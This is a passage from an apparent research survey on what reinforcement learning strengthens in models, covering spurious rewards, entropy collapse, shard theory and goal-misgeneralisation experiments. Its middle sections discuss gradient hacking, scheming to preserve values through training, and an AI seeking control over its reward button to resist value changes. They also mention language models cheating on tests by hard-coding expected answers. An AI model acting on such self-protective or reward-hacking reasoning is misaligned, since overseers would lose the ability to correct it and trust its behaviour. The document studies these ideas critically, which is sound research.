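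An amplified habit can fade, however. With rewards for correct answers, the use of code also rose sharply at first, but fell as the model got better at reasoning in ordinary language. After 150 steps, it used code on 237 of the 500 problems, compared with 325 before training. Before training, a related model, Qwen2.5-7B, used code in 92.2% of its answers, but was right 39.9% of the time with code and 61.5% without. Rewarding correct answers made it use code less, and switching to ordinary language accounted for most of its improvement.

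Spurious rewards rarely helped models from other families, such as Llama and OLMo. One possible reason for the difference is that Qwen models had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that such contamination makes these results unreliable. Some of Shao and colleagues' results are also consistent with contamination. On competition problems from 2024, random and incorrect rewards each raised accuracy by 10.2 points. On problems from 2025, written after the models' knowledge cutoff, the rewards not based on correct answers changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

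In reply, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen et al., 2025) reports experiments on training data that do not appear in the published list of sources for Qwen2.5-Math. The evidence that these data are uncontaminated depends on that list being complete. The paper also proposes a model of how spurious rewards could help without contamination.

Contamination would change what spurious rewards amplify, but they would still amplify something learned in pretraining. Qwen's habit of writing code also seems to involve more than recalling whole answers, because the model stayed accurate when researchers changed the numbers in familiar problems. However, it stopped writing code when they retold the same problem as a different story.

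### Fewer kinds of answers

Researchers measure the variety of a model's outputs by their entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, which is zero when one output is certain. In the example with two correct answers, entropy starts at 0.90. When the wrong answer's probability has dropped to 1%, entropy is 0.19 with the ordinary gradient and 0.46 with the natural gradient. Some of this loss is desirable because it comes from dropping a wrong answer. Entropy collapse is a fall so large that the model rarely samples alternatives.

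If each score changes at a rate $\dot s_i$, entropy changes at a rate of

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = -\operatorname{Cov}(\ln p_i,\, \dot s_i)$$

where the covariance weights each output by its probability. Entropy falls when the scores of already likely outputs rise most. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes theoretical work that reaches a similar conclusion for language models. The collapse comes mainly from tokens that are both likely and better rewarded than average.

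Rising accuracy can hide a loss of variety. Suppose a model solves each of 100 problems in 5% of its attempts. With 64 attempts per problem, it would solve about 96 of them at least once. If training then raises the success rate to 90% on half of the problems and lowers it to zero on the rest, average accuracy rises from 5% to 45%, but the model can solve only 50 problems, however often it tries.

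Zhao and colleagues saw a much milder version of this. In the small model pretrained on all three collections, single-attempt accuracy rose, but the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts fell slightly towards the end of training.

Results like this have led to debate about whether reinforcement learning teaches language models new abilities or only makes them use old ones more reliably. Barzdukas and colleagues cite *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) as evidence that reinforcement learning may mainly strengthen existing abilities. Random rewards are an extreme case, since they contain no information about how to solve a problem.

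Informative rewards seem to do more than shift a model toward one of its existing styles. When Shao and colleagues rewarded correct answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 28.2% to 88.3% on the 103 problems it answered in ordinary language both before and after training. Zhao and colleagues also found that training on easier problems improved performance on harder ones. Neither result settles the debate, because the models might already have been able to solve the harder problems occasionally.

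The answer also depends on what counts as new. If a model finds a solution once in a million attempts before training and nine times in ten afterwards, training has not made any new output possible, but users would reasonably call the ability new.

### Keeping rare answers in play

A common safeguard is a divergence penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from its starting policy. If $p_i^0$ is the starting probability of answer $i$ and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best policy has

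$$p_i \propto p_i^0\, e^{r_i/\beta}$$

Two equally rewarded answers then have the same ratio as at the start, 6 to 1 in the example, so the penalty opposes a widening lead but preserves the original one.

When Zhao and colleagues made this penalty ten times stronger, their small model still answered mostly in TinyGSM's format but continued to give some answers in ordinary language. Its accuracy on single attempts was about the same as with the weaker penalty, and the share of problems it solved within 64 attempts no longer fell.

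An entropy bonus instead rewards the policy for spreading probability across answers. The best policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to $e^{r_i/\beta}$, so equally good answers become equally likely, whatever their initial probabilities. With $\beta = 0.2$, the two correct answers in the example would each have a probability of 49.8%.

This works less well for language models, which may choose among 100,000 tokens at every step. If two tokens were right and all the others wrong, the same bonus would leave the two right ones with a combined probability of only 0.3%. A much smaller bonus would avoid this but do less to help rare answers catch up.

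Many recent remedies therefore target particular tokens. Clip-Higher raises the upper clipping limit so that rare tokens can gain more probability in one round. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov restrict updates on the tokens that contribute most to entropy collapse. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) applies its strongest divergence penalty to tokens that are already nearly certain and still being reinforced.

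According to *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025), more random sampling delays entropy collapse but doesn't prevent it. Neither more nor less variety is always better. Chen et al. found that clipping under spurious rewards lowers entropy, but that lowering entropy is not enough to improve performance.

Exploration can also come from outside the policy. If Schaul and colleagues' agent chose one of its two actions at random 10% of the time, it would take the rewarded action about 5% of the time on a skill with a success rate of 0.1%, or fifty times as often. In their simulations, the plateaus disappeared when the agent chose all its training actions at random.

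Trainers can also give rare correct answers a larger reward. If the rare answer in the example received 2 instead of 1, the average reward would be 0.8, and both correct answers' scores would rise by 0.12. The ratio of their probabilities would stay fixed for the moment, and a reward above 2 would let the rare answer catch up. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes methods that promote rarely seen answers and reports that they reduce entropy collapse while improving accuracy.

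### A more frequent behaviour is not always a stronger circuit

In the policy gradient formula, $s_i$ is the score of an answer, and many circuits may contribute to it. A behaviour can become more common because the circuit that carries it out has grown, or because another circuit activates that circuit more often.

In another experiment, Barzdukas and colleagues taught a model to imitate two policies, Alice and Bob. Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the opposite. The questions were otherwise identical. After training with rewards on A alone, the model almost always began its responses with "I am Alice". Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A and fell from 40% to zero on B.

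The model still had the ability to answer the questions labelled B, since it could answer the same questions under the other label. The outcome resembles goal misgeneralisation, in which a capable model pursues the wrong goal outside its training conditions. A small change to whatever selects the opening name could have produced this outcome, even if the circuits for answering and refusing stayed the same.

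Shao and colleagues made Qwen2.5-Math-7B reason in code more often without changing its weights, by starting its answers with "Let's solve this using Python". Its accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4%, so its circuits for reasoning in code were already strong enough to help. Training with random rewards may mainly have made the model use these circuits more often. That would also explain why the training did not improve accuracy on problems where the model already used code.

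*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the change inside the network and claims to identify layers through which spurious rewards switch a model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. But it treats questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards. The model could also have started getting them right by writing code, so this method may count improved reasoning as memorisation.

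To show that reinforcement learning had strengthened a particular circuit, researchers would need to identify the circuit before training and measure, before and after, how much it contributes when active. They would also need to test the circuit that selects it, because training may have changed only the selection. In that case, the circuits behind a suppressed behaviour may survive almost intact, like the chatbot's unused French circuit, until a new prompt or reward brings them back into use.

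## Shard theory's claim that values protect themselves

When a model's behaviour determines which of its circuits get trained, a learned value could affect its own training. Shard theory, developed mainly by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, claims that this happens in people and could happen in AI systems. In an interview with Pope, the podcast AXRP (2023) described the theory as a perspective on AI alignment that focuses on how AI training resembles human learning within a lifetime.

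A shard is a computation that becomes active in certain contexts and steers behaviour while it is active. Someone who reaches for crisps whenever a bag is open, but hardly thinks of them otherwise, would have a crisps shard. According to the theory, a person's values consist of many shards rather than one overall goal.

### How rewards build shards

Shards grow through credit assignment, the process that determines which earlier thoughts and actions a reward strengthens. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary of Pope and Turner's essay of that name, gives the example of seeing a friend smile, which triggers a reward in the brain. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. Those thoughts then come up more often in similar situations.

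Udell's overview, *Shard Theory*, suggests that this process could be quite crude. The brain might strengthen every computation from the last 30 seconds that was not already running before then. When a baby finds a lollipop, this rule would strengthen useful movements and random twitches alike. Over time, computations that regularly help bring about the reward keep gaining strength, but the twitches don't, because they are just as likely to come before something unpleasant. Udell therefore expects simple agents to learn many different stand-ins for reward.

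Simple shards can also combine. If crying brings a lollipop within reach and the baby then grabs it, the reward strengthens both the crying and the grabbing. Larger shards form from chains like this and respond to a wider range of situations.

In Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), a person trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts trash in a bin. The reward strengthens the computations active at the time, which are about trash, and doesn't automatically create a desire for the button to be pressed. Turner concludes that reinforcement learning probably won't produce agents that mainly want reward, though he expects weaker, secondary values about reward. An agent that already acts for the sake of reward would be an exception, because its rewards would strengthen that motive.

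### What a policy gradient strengthens

In November 2022, Turner corrected the essay's claim that policy gradient methods reinforce the computations that came before a reward, writing that this "is not true in general". The revised version says that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations.

A small calculation shows the difference. Suppose one computation favours an action with strength $a$, another opposes it with strength $b$, and the agent takes the action with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-(a-b)})$. If the agent takes the action and gets a reward that is $A$ above average, the policy gradient changes the strengths by

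$$\Delta a = \eta A(1-p), \qquad \Delta b = -\eta A(1-p)$$

Both computations were active before the reward, but one gets stronger and the other weaker. A third computation that was active without affecting the choice doesn't change.

The factor $1-p$ also limits how far a successful shard can grow. When the agent takes the action 99% of the time, each update is a fiftieth of its size at 50%, even if $A$ stays the same. In practice $A$ shrinks too, because the average reward rises towards the reward for the action. A shard that reliably earns its usual reward therefore gets little further reinforcement, so it can entrench itself only if its rivals stay weak.

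Existing shards may have another advantage, though. Turner suggests that training can extend a behaviour the network has already learned more easily than it can create a new one. For example, someone who already runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear can learn to run from large furry animals in general, rather than develop a separate response to bears.

In September 2023, Turner limited the essay's claims to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly instead of planning with a model of the environment. Critics replied that this restriction isn't enough, because a model-free method can train a network that does its own planning, and the network could plan to get reward.

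### How a value can shape its training without foresight

The first step in shard theory's account of self-protection needs no planning. A shard leads the agent into situations where following that shard earns reward, and the agent gets less practice at everything else.

The household robot that stays out of the kitchen shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose it spends a fraction $x$ of its tasks tidying, which earns an average reward of 0.8. It spends the rest in the kitchen, where it cooks correctly with probability $q$ and earns 1 when it does. If $s$ is the log-odds of choosing to tidy and $c$ the log-odds of cooking correctly, the ordinary policy gradient gives

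$$\frac{ds}{dt} = x(1-x)(0.8-q), \qquad \frac{dc}{dt} = (1-x)\,q(1-q)$$

At the start, the robot spends 99% of its tasks tidying, and when it cooks, it does so correctly half the time. Tidying earns more, so the share of tasks it spends in the kitchen falls to about 0.4%. Its cooking still improves on these rare visits and eventually earns as much as tidying, but this takes about 1,200 units of time. If its owners scheduled half of its tasks in the kitchen, its cooking would catch up in 13 units.

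This counts as self-protection under the controlled test, because cutting the link between the value and its training data lets the rival develop about 90 times faster. The effect is temporary in this model only because the robot never completely stops visiting the kitchen. An agent that always picks the option with the highest estimated reward can get stuck permanently. If all its initial estimates are too low, it will repeat the first path that earns a reward and never find a better one.

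Turner uses limited exploration to explain why learning doesn't inevitably turn people into drug addicts. Some reinforcement learning methods provably find the best policy for a reward, but only under conditions that don't hold in the real world. He points out that an AI that tried every action at least once would quickly kill itself.

The first step therefore requires that the training data come from the agent's own behaviour and that the agent have enough control over which situations it meets. The actions the shard favours must also bring at least as much reward as the alternatives the agent actually tries.

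Not every value can reinforce itself. A shard for drinking juice leads to more juice, and so to more rewards for pursuing it. A shard against killing people has no such loop, because its success produces no new reward. In online discussions of the theory, one participant objected that avoiding mouldy food can also take many steps, such as throwing out old food and buying fresh ingredients. A better distinction may be how much the agent's choices change its reward. If an agent almost never comes close to killing anyone, its prohibition on killing gets little reinforcement, however strong the prohibition is. This matters for safety because many of the values developers care about most are prohibitions.

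### How an agent could foresee a change in its values

The second step requires an agent that can predict how an experience would change it. Udell's main examples are people who turn down heroin and a student who declines a place at a top law school. Heroin would strongly reinforce a shard for taking heroin, and people can foresee that their other values would then have little influence. They avoid heroin while those values still control what they do.

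Turner applies the same reasoning to the trash robot. A capable robot that wants the trash put away might understand that pressing its own reward button would make it care about the button instead, which gives it a reason not to press. But Turner quotes Pope as saying that such an AI would probably still want control over the button, to make sure nobody used it to change its values in ways it didn't endorse. On this view, even an AI that doesn't want reward has a reason to seek power, because power would help it protect its values.

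The heroin example is weaker evidence for shard theory than it first appears, because heroin can also cause illness, poverty and death, so a person with ordinary fixed preferences would avoid it too. The law school example is stronger evidence, because the student is worried about becoming a different person. Udell considers this worry mysterious for a standard agent with a fixed utility function, a single ranking of outcomes. But an agent with one fixed goal would also avoid having that goal replaced, if it knew this could happen. The example supports the claim that agents with foresight protect their values, but it doesn't show that those values consist of shards.

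To protect a value this way, an agent has to know roughly what it values, predict which situations will change that value and in what direction, and have some influence over those situations. The value must also concern the future. A shard that only makes a baby grab visible lollipops would not lead the baby to protect its later interest in lollipops.

Foresight can also work against a value. Turner defines value drift as occurring when reinforcement substantially changes the balance of power among the shards active in everyday situations. In one example, Alice, an atheist, is dating a religious man. Her desire to please him leads her to find other reasons for going to church, such as respect or curiosity. Church then becomes rewarding, and she eventually converts. Readers asked why her atheism wouldn't lead her to resist, since all her shards could use the same knowledge of the world. Turner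 suggested that some planning is unconscious and hidden from other shards, but said he was unsure how this works.

Avoiding a situation also does little to weaken the shard that the situation would activate. Udell describes people who carefully stay away from bars but binge when they come across alcohol. According to the theory, their other values keep them away from anything that would activate an alcohol shard. Like the chatbot's unused French circuit, an inactive rival can survive further training, so avoidance can preserve both the protected value and its rival.

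Some versions of the theory also predict that the most strategic shards will end up in control. For example, a shard for staying healthy might lead someone to avoid a sweet shop, so the shard for sweets isn't reinforced there. If this happens often enough, the simpler shard gradually loses influence over what the person does.

### What changes when developers fix the data

Udell defines supervised learning as reinforcement learning in which the model's outputs don't affect its future observations. Developers choose the examples, and the model's behaviour affects only the size of its error on each one. Much of language-model training lies between this and the model having full control over its training data, because developers choose the questions but the model produces the answers.

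| What developers fix | What the model's behaviour can change | Self-reinforcement without foresight | Self-protection with foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and right answers | The error on each example | No, because the model can't choose its training situations | No control over the data, though an agent can still leave training little to correct |
| Questions only | Which answers training can reward | Yes, among answers to the same question | Possible, if the agent avoids answers whose reward would change it |
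| The environment and the reward | Situations as well as actions | Yes, if the agent has enough control | Possible, if it can also predict what each situation would do |

Gradient starvation can still keep a rival from being learned when the data are fixed, but this happens because the incumbent is already accurate. It would not show that a learned value had protected itself.

Developers can also control part of the data when it matters most. A robot might press its reward button by accident early in training, so Turner suggests keeping the button out of reach until the robot can predict what pressing it would do. This would preserve whatever values the robot already has, so it helps only if those values are good.

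People may have some control even over data that seem fixed, because they choose what to think about. Udell suggests that shards might influence which experiences the brain replays when it learns to predict the world, for instance by making a person try not to think certain thoughts. He says this might explain why people get better at learning from their mistakes, which shard theory otherwise has trouble explaining. In ordinary supervised training, a network has no such control over its examples.

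### Could a circuit influence its own updates?

Even a network that can't control which data it trains on determines what it computes on that data. It might be able to exploit this to influence how training changes it, a possibility AI safety researchers call gradient hacking.

Turner describes a human version in which a villain kidnaps someone and stimulates the reward centre of their brain to turn them into an addict. Credit assignment can only strengthen thoughts the victim actually has, so if they could convincingly imagine saving a puppy when the reward came, the reward would strengthen their altruism. Turner later said the trick was not feasible for real people. One reader added that it could work only if such events were rare and predictable, since an agent that constantly detached its thinking from reality would be useless.

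It is harder to see how a network could do this, because gradient descent doesn't rely on guesses about which thoughts were responsible. It adjusts every weight that affects the loss, including those of any circuit that might interfere. If weakening that circuit would reduce the loss, gradient descent weakens it.

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a value of strength $u$ adds $cu$ to the loss. A protective mechanism of strength $v$ makes the network perform worse whenever the value moves away from its present strength of 1, so that

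$$L = c\,u + v\,|1-u|$$

If $v$ is larger than $c$, any small reduction in $u$ increases the loss, so gradient descent preserves the value. But whenever $u$ deviates from 1, which this mechanism is supposed to prevent, gradient descent also reduces $v$ and so weakens the mechanism. Real training is noisy, so this will happen often. With $c = 1$, $v = 2$ and an average deviation of 0.01, the mechanism becomes too weak to protect the value after about 100 units of time.

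This doesn't settle the question. If training never disturbed the value, the mechanism would get no gradient either, and only weight decay would weaken it. A capable agent might also use general reasoning to work out how to protect the value each time, and training would preserve that reasoning because it is useful for other things. Gradient descent could still weaken the connection between this reasoning and the protective behaviour, though perhaps more slowly. It is harder to explain how a dedicated mechanism would arise at all, since it does not reduce the loss while it is forming.

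A simpler reply does not require any interference with gradients. Gradient descent changes a value only if the value affects behaviour in training and a change would reduce the loss. An agent that behaves exactly as its developers want, in order to keep its values, leaves almost no error for gradient descent to correct. This is the scheming that Carlsmith discusses. It is compatible with the rule that gradient descent alters every weight that increases the loss, because the agent's value does not increase the loss on the training data. Developers could still expose the value by finding situations where the agent's behaviour differs from what they want, but the agent would have a reason to behave well in any situation it recognised as training.

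### What reflection does to shards

Pope expects shards that survive training to also survive once an agent starts to think about its own values. Suppose someone's ordinary moral values give little guidance on which charity to support. The person considers utilitarianism, which recommends whatever produces the most total well-being. It helps with charity, but it also has implications for killing and stealing, where the person already has firm values. Pope thinks the person would look for conflicts between the old values and the new one, then adjust the new value, restrict it to certain questions or reject it.

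Pope calls this a negotiation between shards and thinks AI systems trained on complex tasks would probably do something similar. The negotiation would protect established values even if the agent had no control over its training data, since the agent would adopt a new value only after checking it against the old ones. Pope explains why a person or AI would have reason to do this, but he does not show from how gradient descent works that a network would learn to do it.

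Udell concludes that if AI developers managed to instil some human values alongside many strange ones, the human values would be "our representatives on the inside" and could secure part of what people care about. But *Value drift threat models* argues that one shard perfectly aligned with humans, in an AI with a thousand shards, would not be enough, because training shaped all the shards to do well together on some measure and the aligned shard is only one part of that arrangement.

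Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, doubts that the strength of a shard predicts what it will become. He criticizes Turner's proposal for training an AI to value diamonds, arguing that the AI would need training on tasks that require thinking to become intelligent, and that this would also reward goals such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. He suggests that its interest in diamonds might split into interests in glittering things, stones cut in certain ways and being close to diamonds.

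The outcome depends on how the AI resolves conflicts among these goals. Soares gives the example of a person who enjoys mocking an opposing group but feels slightly uneasy about it. The enjoyment is much stronger, yet after reflection the person might decide that the unease was right. So a shard that dominated behaviour throughout training could still lose its influence afterwards. Pope's account allows for compromises between values but doesn't predict which values will win.

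### Whether the theory makes precise predictions

Shard theory has no agreed procedure for finding a shard in a network. Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher who sympathised with many of its intuitions, said in 2022 that he was unsure what a shard was or how to identify one, even in himself. He thought the theory's supporters should prioritise a working definition. Without one, researchers could attribute almost any behaviour to some shard after the fact.

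Shard theory also predicts both that values depend heavily on the order of an agent's experiences and that developers can learn to shape the final values reliably. These predictions are in tension, but they could both be true if the effect of order is regular enough to predict. If tiny differences in the starting weights decide the outcome, as they do in competition between some circuits, choosing the rewards carefully would not be enough.

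A more severe complaint is that shard theory isn't a theory, because it restates the common assumption that neural networks are collections of rules of thumb. Turner replied that his view was more specific, since it concerns how intelligence develops from simple shards that connect and build on one another. But he also said that he had burned out before getting beyond the basics, and that further theory had seemed less important before he had confirmed that real systems develop several context-dependent shards. He later found evidence for such shards in a network trained to solve mazes, but that evidence concerns whether an agent can have several goals, not whether the goals protect themselves.

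The evidence from humans is mixed. Many human values are partly heritable, which the psychologist Geoffrey Miller considers a serious problem for a theory that says values come from experience. Turner replied that genes could affect how the brain learns without encoding particular values, just as mathematical ability can be heritable even though evolution had little reason to build in mathematics. *Shard theory is it true for humans* finds that the theory's emphasis on context fits research on conditioning, but that the theory leaves out top-down influences, which may make value learning less local than the theory assumes.

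Udell himself wrote that shard theory was "probably not going to pan out", though he considered rival theories poorly supported too. Turner has continued to defend his claim about reward. In a later essay, he argued that when language models cheat on tasks, for instance by writing a test's expected answers into their code, they are usually finding unintended solutions rather than pursuing reward for its own sake. The distinction is reasonable, but the same cheating could come from either motive, so examples of it can't settle the question without some way to tell the motives apart.

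### Ranking motivations by how they get selected

The behavioural selection model that Mallen and Shlegeris proposed in 2025 avoids some of these problems. It ranks motivations by how much they contribute to their own selection, whether or not the agent foresees this effect. It doesn't require a motivation to be a distinct shard, or a network to have any particular structure.

The trash robot shows how such a ranking could work. Suppose the robot has one motive for putting trash in the bin and another for getting its trainer to press the button. Sometimes hiding the trash under a rug earns a reward, while taking the time to find the bin does not. Suppose the first motive therefore leads to reward 90% of the time and the second 100% of the time, and each round of training multiplies a motive's influence by its success rate. Even if the second motive started with only 1% of the influence, it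 would match the first after about 44 rounds. The first motive's larger initial influence delays this but can't prevent it.

If the trainer rewards only trash that ends up in the bin, both motives succeed equally often and their ratio stays at 99 to 1. Turner similarly argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that selecting for reward selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects just as much.

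Much of the disagreement about reward therefore concerns how often real training can distinguish between such motives. Chan expects it to do so more often as AI systems learn a wider range of tasks, because fewer stand-ins will match the reward on all of them, while a motive for getting reward would match it everywhere. Turner accepts that broad training could reinforce thoughts about reward across many tasks, but points out that it selects just as strongly for doing the tasks themselves. Which motive gains more would then depend on what the agent had learned first and how easily training could extend it.

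The model also allows for self-protection through scheming, since training would select a schemer's motive as strongly as an honest wish to help. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on the motivation behind it. Because selection can't separate motives that produce the same behaviour in training, predicting which one the AI will have requires other information, such as which was easier to learn. The model also doesn't predict what the AI would conclude if it reflected on its motives, a gap that Mallen acknowledged and that Soares had pointed to in shard theory.

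## Experiments on which goals and dispositions win and last

Researchers can find out which of two equally rewarded motives an agent has learned by changing the environment after training so that the motives lead to different actions. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) did this with agents that play simple video games.

### Agents that learn a substitute goal

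In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left end of a level and earns a reward for reaching a coin, dodging enemies on the way. During training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. It had apparently learned to move right, which earned just as much reward during training as seeking the coin.

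Agents were much more likely to go for the coin if its position had been random in just 2% of their training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar result from a replication, in which an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of each level also collected coins everywhere else. Exceptions to a shortcut similarly help classifiers learn reliable features.

These results bear on the claim about blocked rivals but concern only behaviour. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) examined a CoinRun agent's internal state in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* and concluded that it probably did not represent the coin at all. If so, the coin circuit never formed, as gradient starvation predicts when a substitute goal works every time. The image classifiers in earlier experiments, by contrast, had often learned the neglected feature but given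 it too little weight. The decisive test would be to disable the circuit for moving right and see whether a coin circuit then forms during training on the same levels.

A substitute goal can also win when it imperfectly matches the reward. In Langosco and colleagues' Keys and Chests game, opening a chest earned the agent a reward and used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so every key was valuable. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. One possible reason is that the agent comes across keys more often than rewards, which would give key-collecting a head start.

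Different parts of one agent can learn different substitutes for the intended goal. These agents had an actor, which chose actions, and a critic, which predicted future reward and guided the actor's training. In CoinRun, the critic's predictions were highest at the end wall, and a coin's presence did not noticeably change them. When the researchers let agents pass through the wall, the actor kept moving right in all 114 trials, past the point where the critic's predictions were highest.

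Each of these agents trained on one fixed mixture of levels. The experiments therefore show which goals training builds, but they don't test whether an established goal lasts when later training contradicts it.

### Colour, shape and luck

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, apparently because it had learned to respond more to colour than to shape.

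Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the cause by training over 1,000 agents in a simplified maze. An agent receives an image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is a combination of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line in either the red or the green grid. The first hundred agents mostly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as before. But when the choice was between the gem and a green line, many preferred the line.

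The preference for shape in that test seems to have come from the choice of colour channel. An agent that uses the green channel can see both the green line, which has the familiar shape, and the gem. An agent that uses the red channel can see only the gem. This explanation is incomplete, because an agent's preference between red and green lines accounted for only 56% of the variation in its preference between the gem and a red line.

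On a black background, the red and green channels are about equally useful for finding a yellow line. Roughly as many agents preferred red lines as green ones, and the agents differed only in their random seed, which set both the network's starting weights and the mazes it trained on. Of the game experiments, this one comes closest to testing whether a lead widens. The seed decided which channel many agents relied on, but many others had no strong preference, so often neither channel took over. Ramanauskas and Şimşek inferred the agents' reliance on each channel from their behaviour and did not track how strong it was as training went on.

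Luck can also produce rare goals. Among 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A developer who trained only ten agents would probably not have seen this preference.

### Looking for goals inside a network

Langosco and colleagues also trained the maze agent in which Alex Turner found evidence of context-dependent shards. In training, the agent had to reach cheese that was always somewhere in the five-by-five region at the top right of the maze. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) tested the agent with the cheese elsewhere. In about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and the top-right corner diverged, the agent reached the cheese 71% of the time and otherwise usually ignored it.

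The choice depended on the situation, and the researchers could predict it with 82.4% accuracy from three distances, including the one from the fork to the cheese. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they controlled for path length, which suggests that seeing cheese nearby activates the goal of reaching it.

Halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels appeared to track the cheese. To test whether they affected behaviour, the researchers replaced the values in these channels with values from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases if the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% if it was in the same place. They could also draw the agent towards many parts of a maze by raising one of the 32,768 numbers in that layer. Moving the real cheese worked better, so the network probably had other circuits for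 finding cheese.

Strengthening one goal did not simply weaken the other. The researchers made a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's internal activity in a maze without cheese from its activity in the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector during a run made the agent much less likely to seek the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a vector for the corner attracted the agent to the corner, but subtracting it did not repel the agent.

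Mini and colleagues measured internal mechanisms only in a finished network, so they did not directly test any of the four claims about training. Their results do show that a goal of reaching the corner did not prevent circuits for finding cheese from developing. The difference from CoinRun makes sense if exceptions matter, because the cheese could be on any of 25 squares and going to the top right was not always enough to reach it. Langosco and colleagues trained 15 such networks, with the cheese placed in regions ranging from one square to 15 by 15. Comparing all 15 would show how much the cheese's position must vary before a network develops circuits for finding it.

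*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, a research post from June 2025, studied an agent that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. It first tried to read the agent's next goal from its internal activity. Simple classifiers did this accurately, but they did just as well when given only what the agent could see. Editing the activity along the directions the classifiers had found did not change what the agent pursued.

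Changing the weights worked better. After the agent had trained for a billion steps on the ordinary game, copies of it trained for another 50 million steps with a reward for only one activity, such as killing cows or making torches, and a strong penalty on changing the weights. Copying the 500 to 50,000 most changed weights, out of 5 million, into the original agent was enough to match the retrained agent's performance at the new task.

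This is weak evidence against the old goals having a lasting hold, since new rewards changed the agent's behaviour after only a twentieth as much training. But most of the new tasks were already useful in the ordinary game, so training may only have strengthened habits the agent already had. The post also suggests this, comparing the change to a shift in the relative strength of shards. The experiment also measured success at the new task, which could rise without the old goals getting weaker. When the researcher copied in the weights for two tasks at once, the agent generally pursued both. The penalty favoured small changes, which makes the small number of weights less surprising.

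### Which training stage sets a model's values

Language models go through several stages of training, so their developers can check whether values from one stage survive the next. After pretraining, supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers. Preference optimisation then makes it more likely to give answers that people prefer.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four Llama and Qwen models through these two later stages. They asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as support, opposition or neutrality. They measured values by these classifications, so the study concerns behaviour and doesn't identify circuits.

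Supervised fine-tuning changed the answers quickly. Training a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised its share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, with most of the increase in the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-generated instructions, barely raised its share of neutral answers but raised its share of supportive ones by 15 points. These changes matched the data, since 72.3% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive.

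Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference optimisation with standard datasets then causes little or no change, but their numbers are less clear-cut. The SimPO method raised support by 18 points on immigration, more than fine-tuning on Alpaca had, and by 27 points on climate change. The changes were smaller with some other methods and topics. The preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually took similar positions and differed mainly in style, so the training put little pressure on the values the model already had. Values that survive such training therefore have at most the weak form of a lasting hold.

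For a stronger test, the researchers wrote pairs of answers that took opposite sides and rewarded either support or opposition. PPO, the method used for the game-playing agents, hardly moved the models in either direction. The divergence penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting policy, is a more likely reason than a shortage of opposing answers to reinforce. Weakening the penalty allowed more change, and PPO also failed to increase supportive answers, which were already common. Such a penalty can make a model's initial dispositions persist even if gradient descent doesn't favor established circuits.

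DPO, a method that learns directly from pairs of answers, strongly increased supportive answers when training favoured them. When training favoured opposition, which had been rare, it moved the model only part of the way. If $\pi_0$ is the starting model's probability of an answer, $\pi$ its current probability, and $w$ and $l$ the preferred and rejected answers, DPO minimises

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(w)}{\pi_0(w)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(l)}{\pi_0(l)}\right), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

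where $\beta$ is a constant. Bhatia and colleagues explain the asymmetry by a stronger gradient for answers that the starting model already considered likely. At the start of training, however, both ratios are 1 for every pair, so each pair gives the log-odds of its preferred answer the same push.

The asymmetry can arise even if training moves the log-odds by equal amounts. If training adds 2 to the log-odds, an answer that starts with a probability of 50% rises to 88%, but one that starts at 10% rises only to 45%. The established stance then stays more common even though it was no more resistant to training. To test whether the earlier fine-tuning has a lasting effect, researchers would also need to train a model on the new preferences without it.

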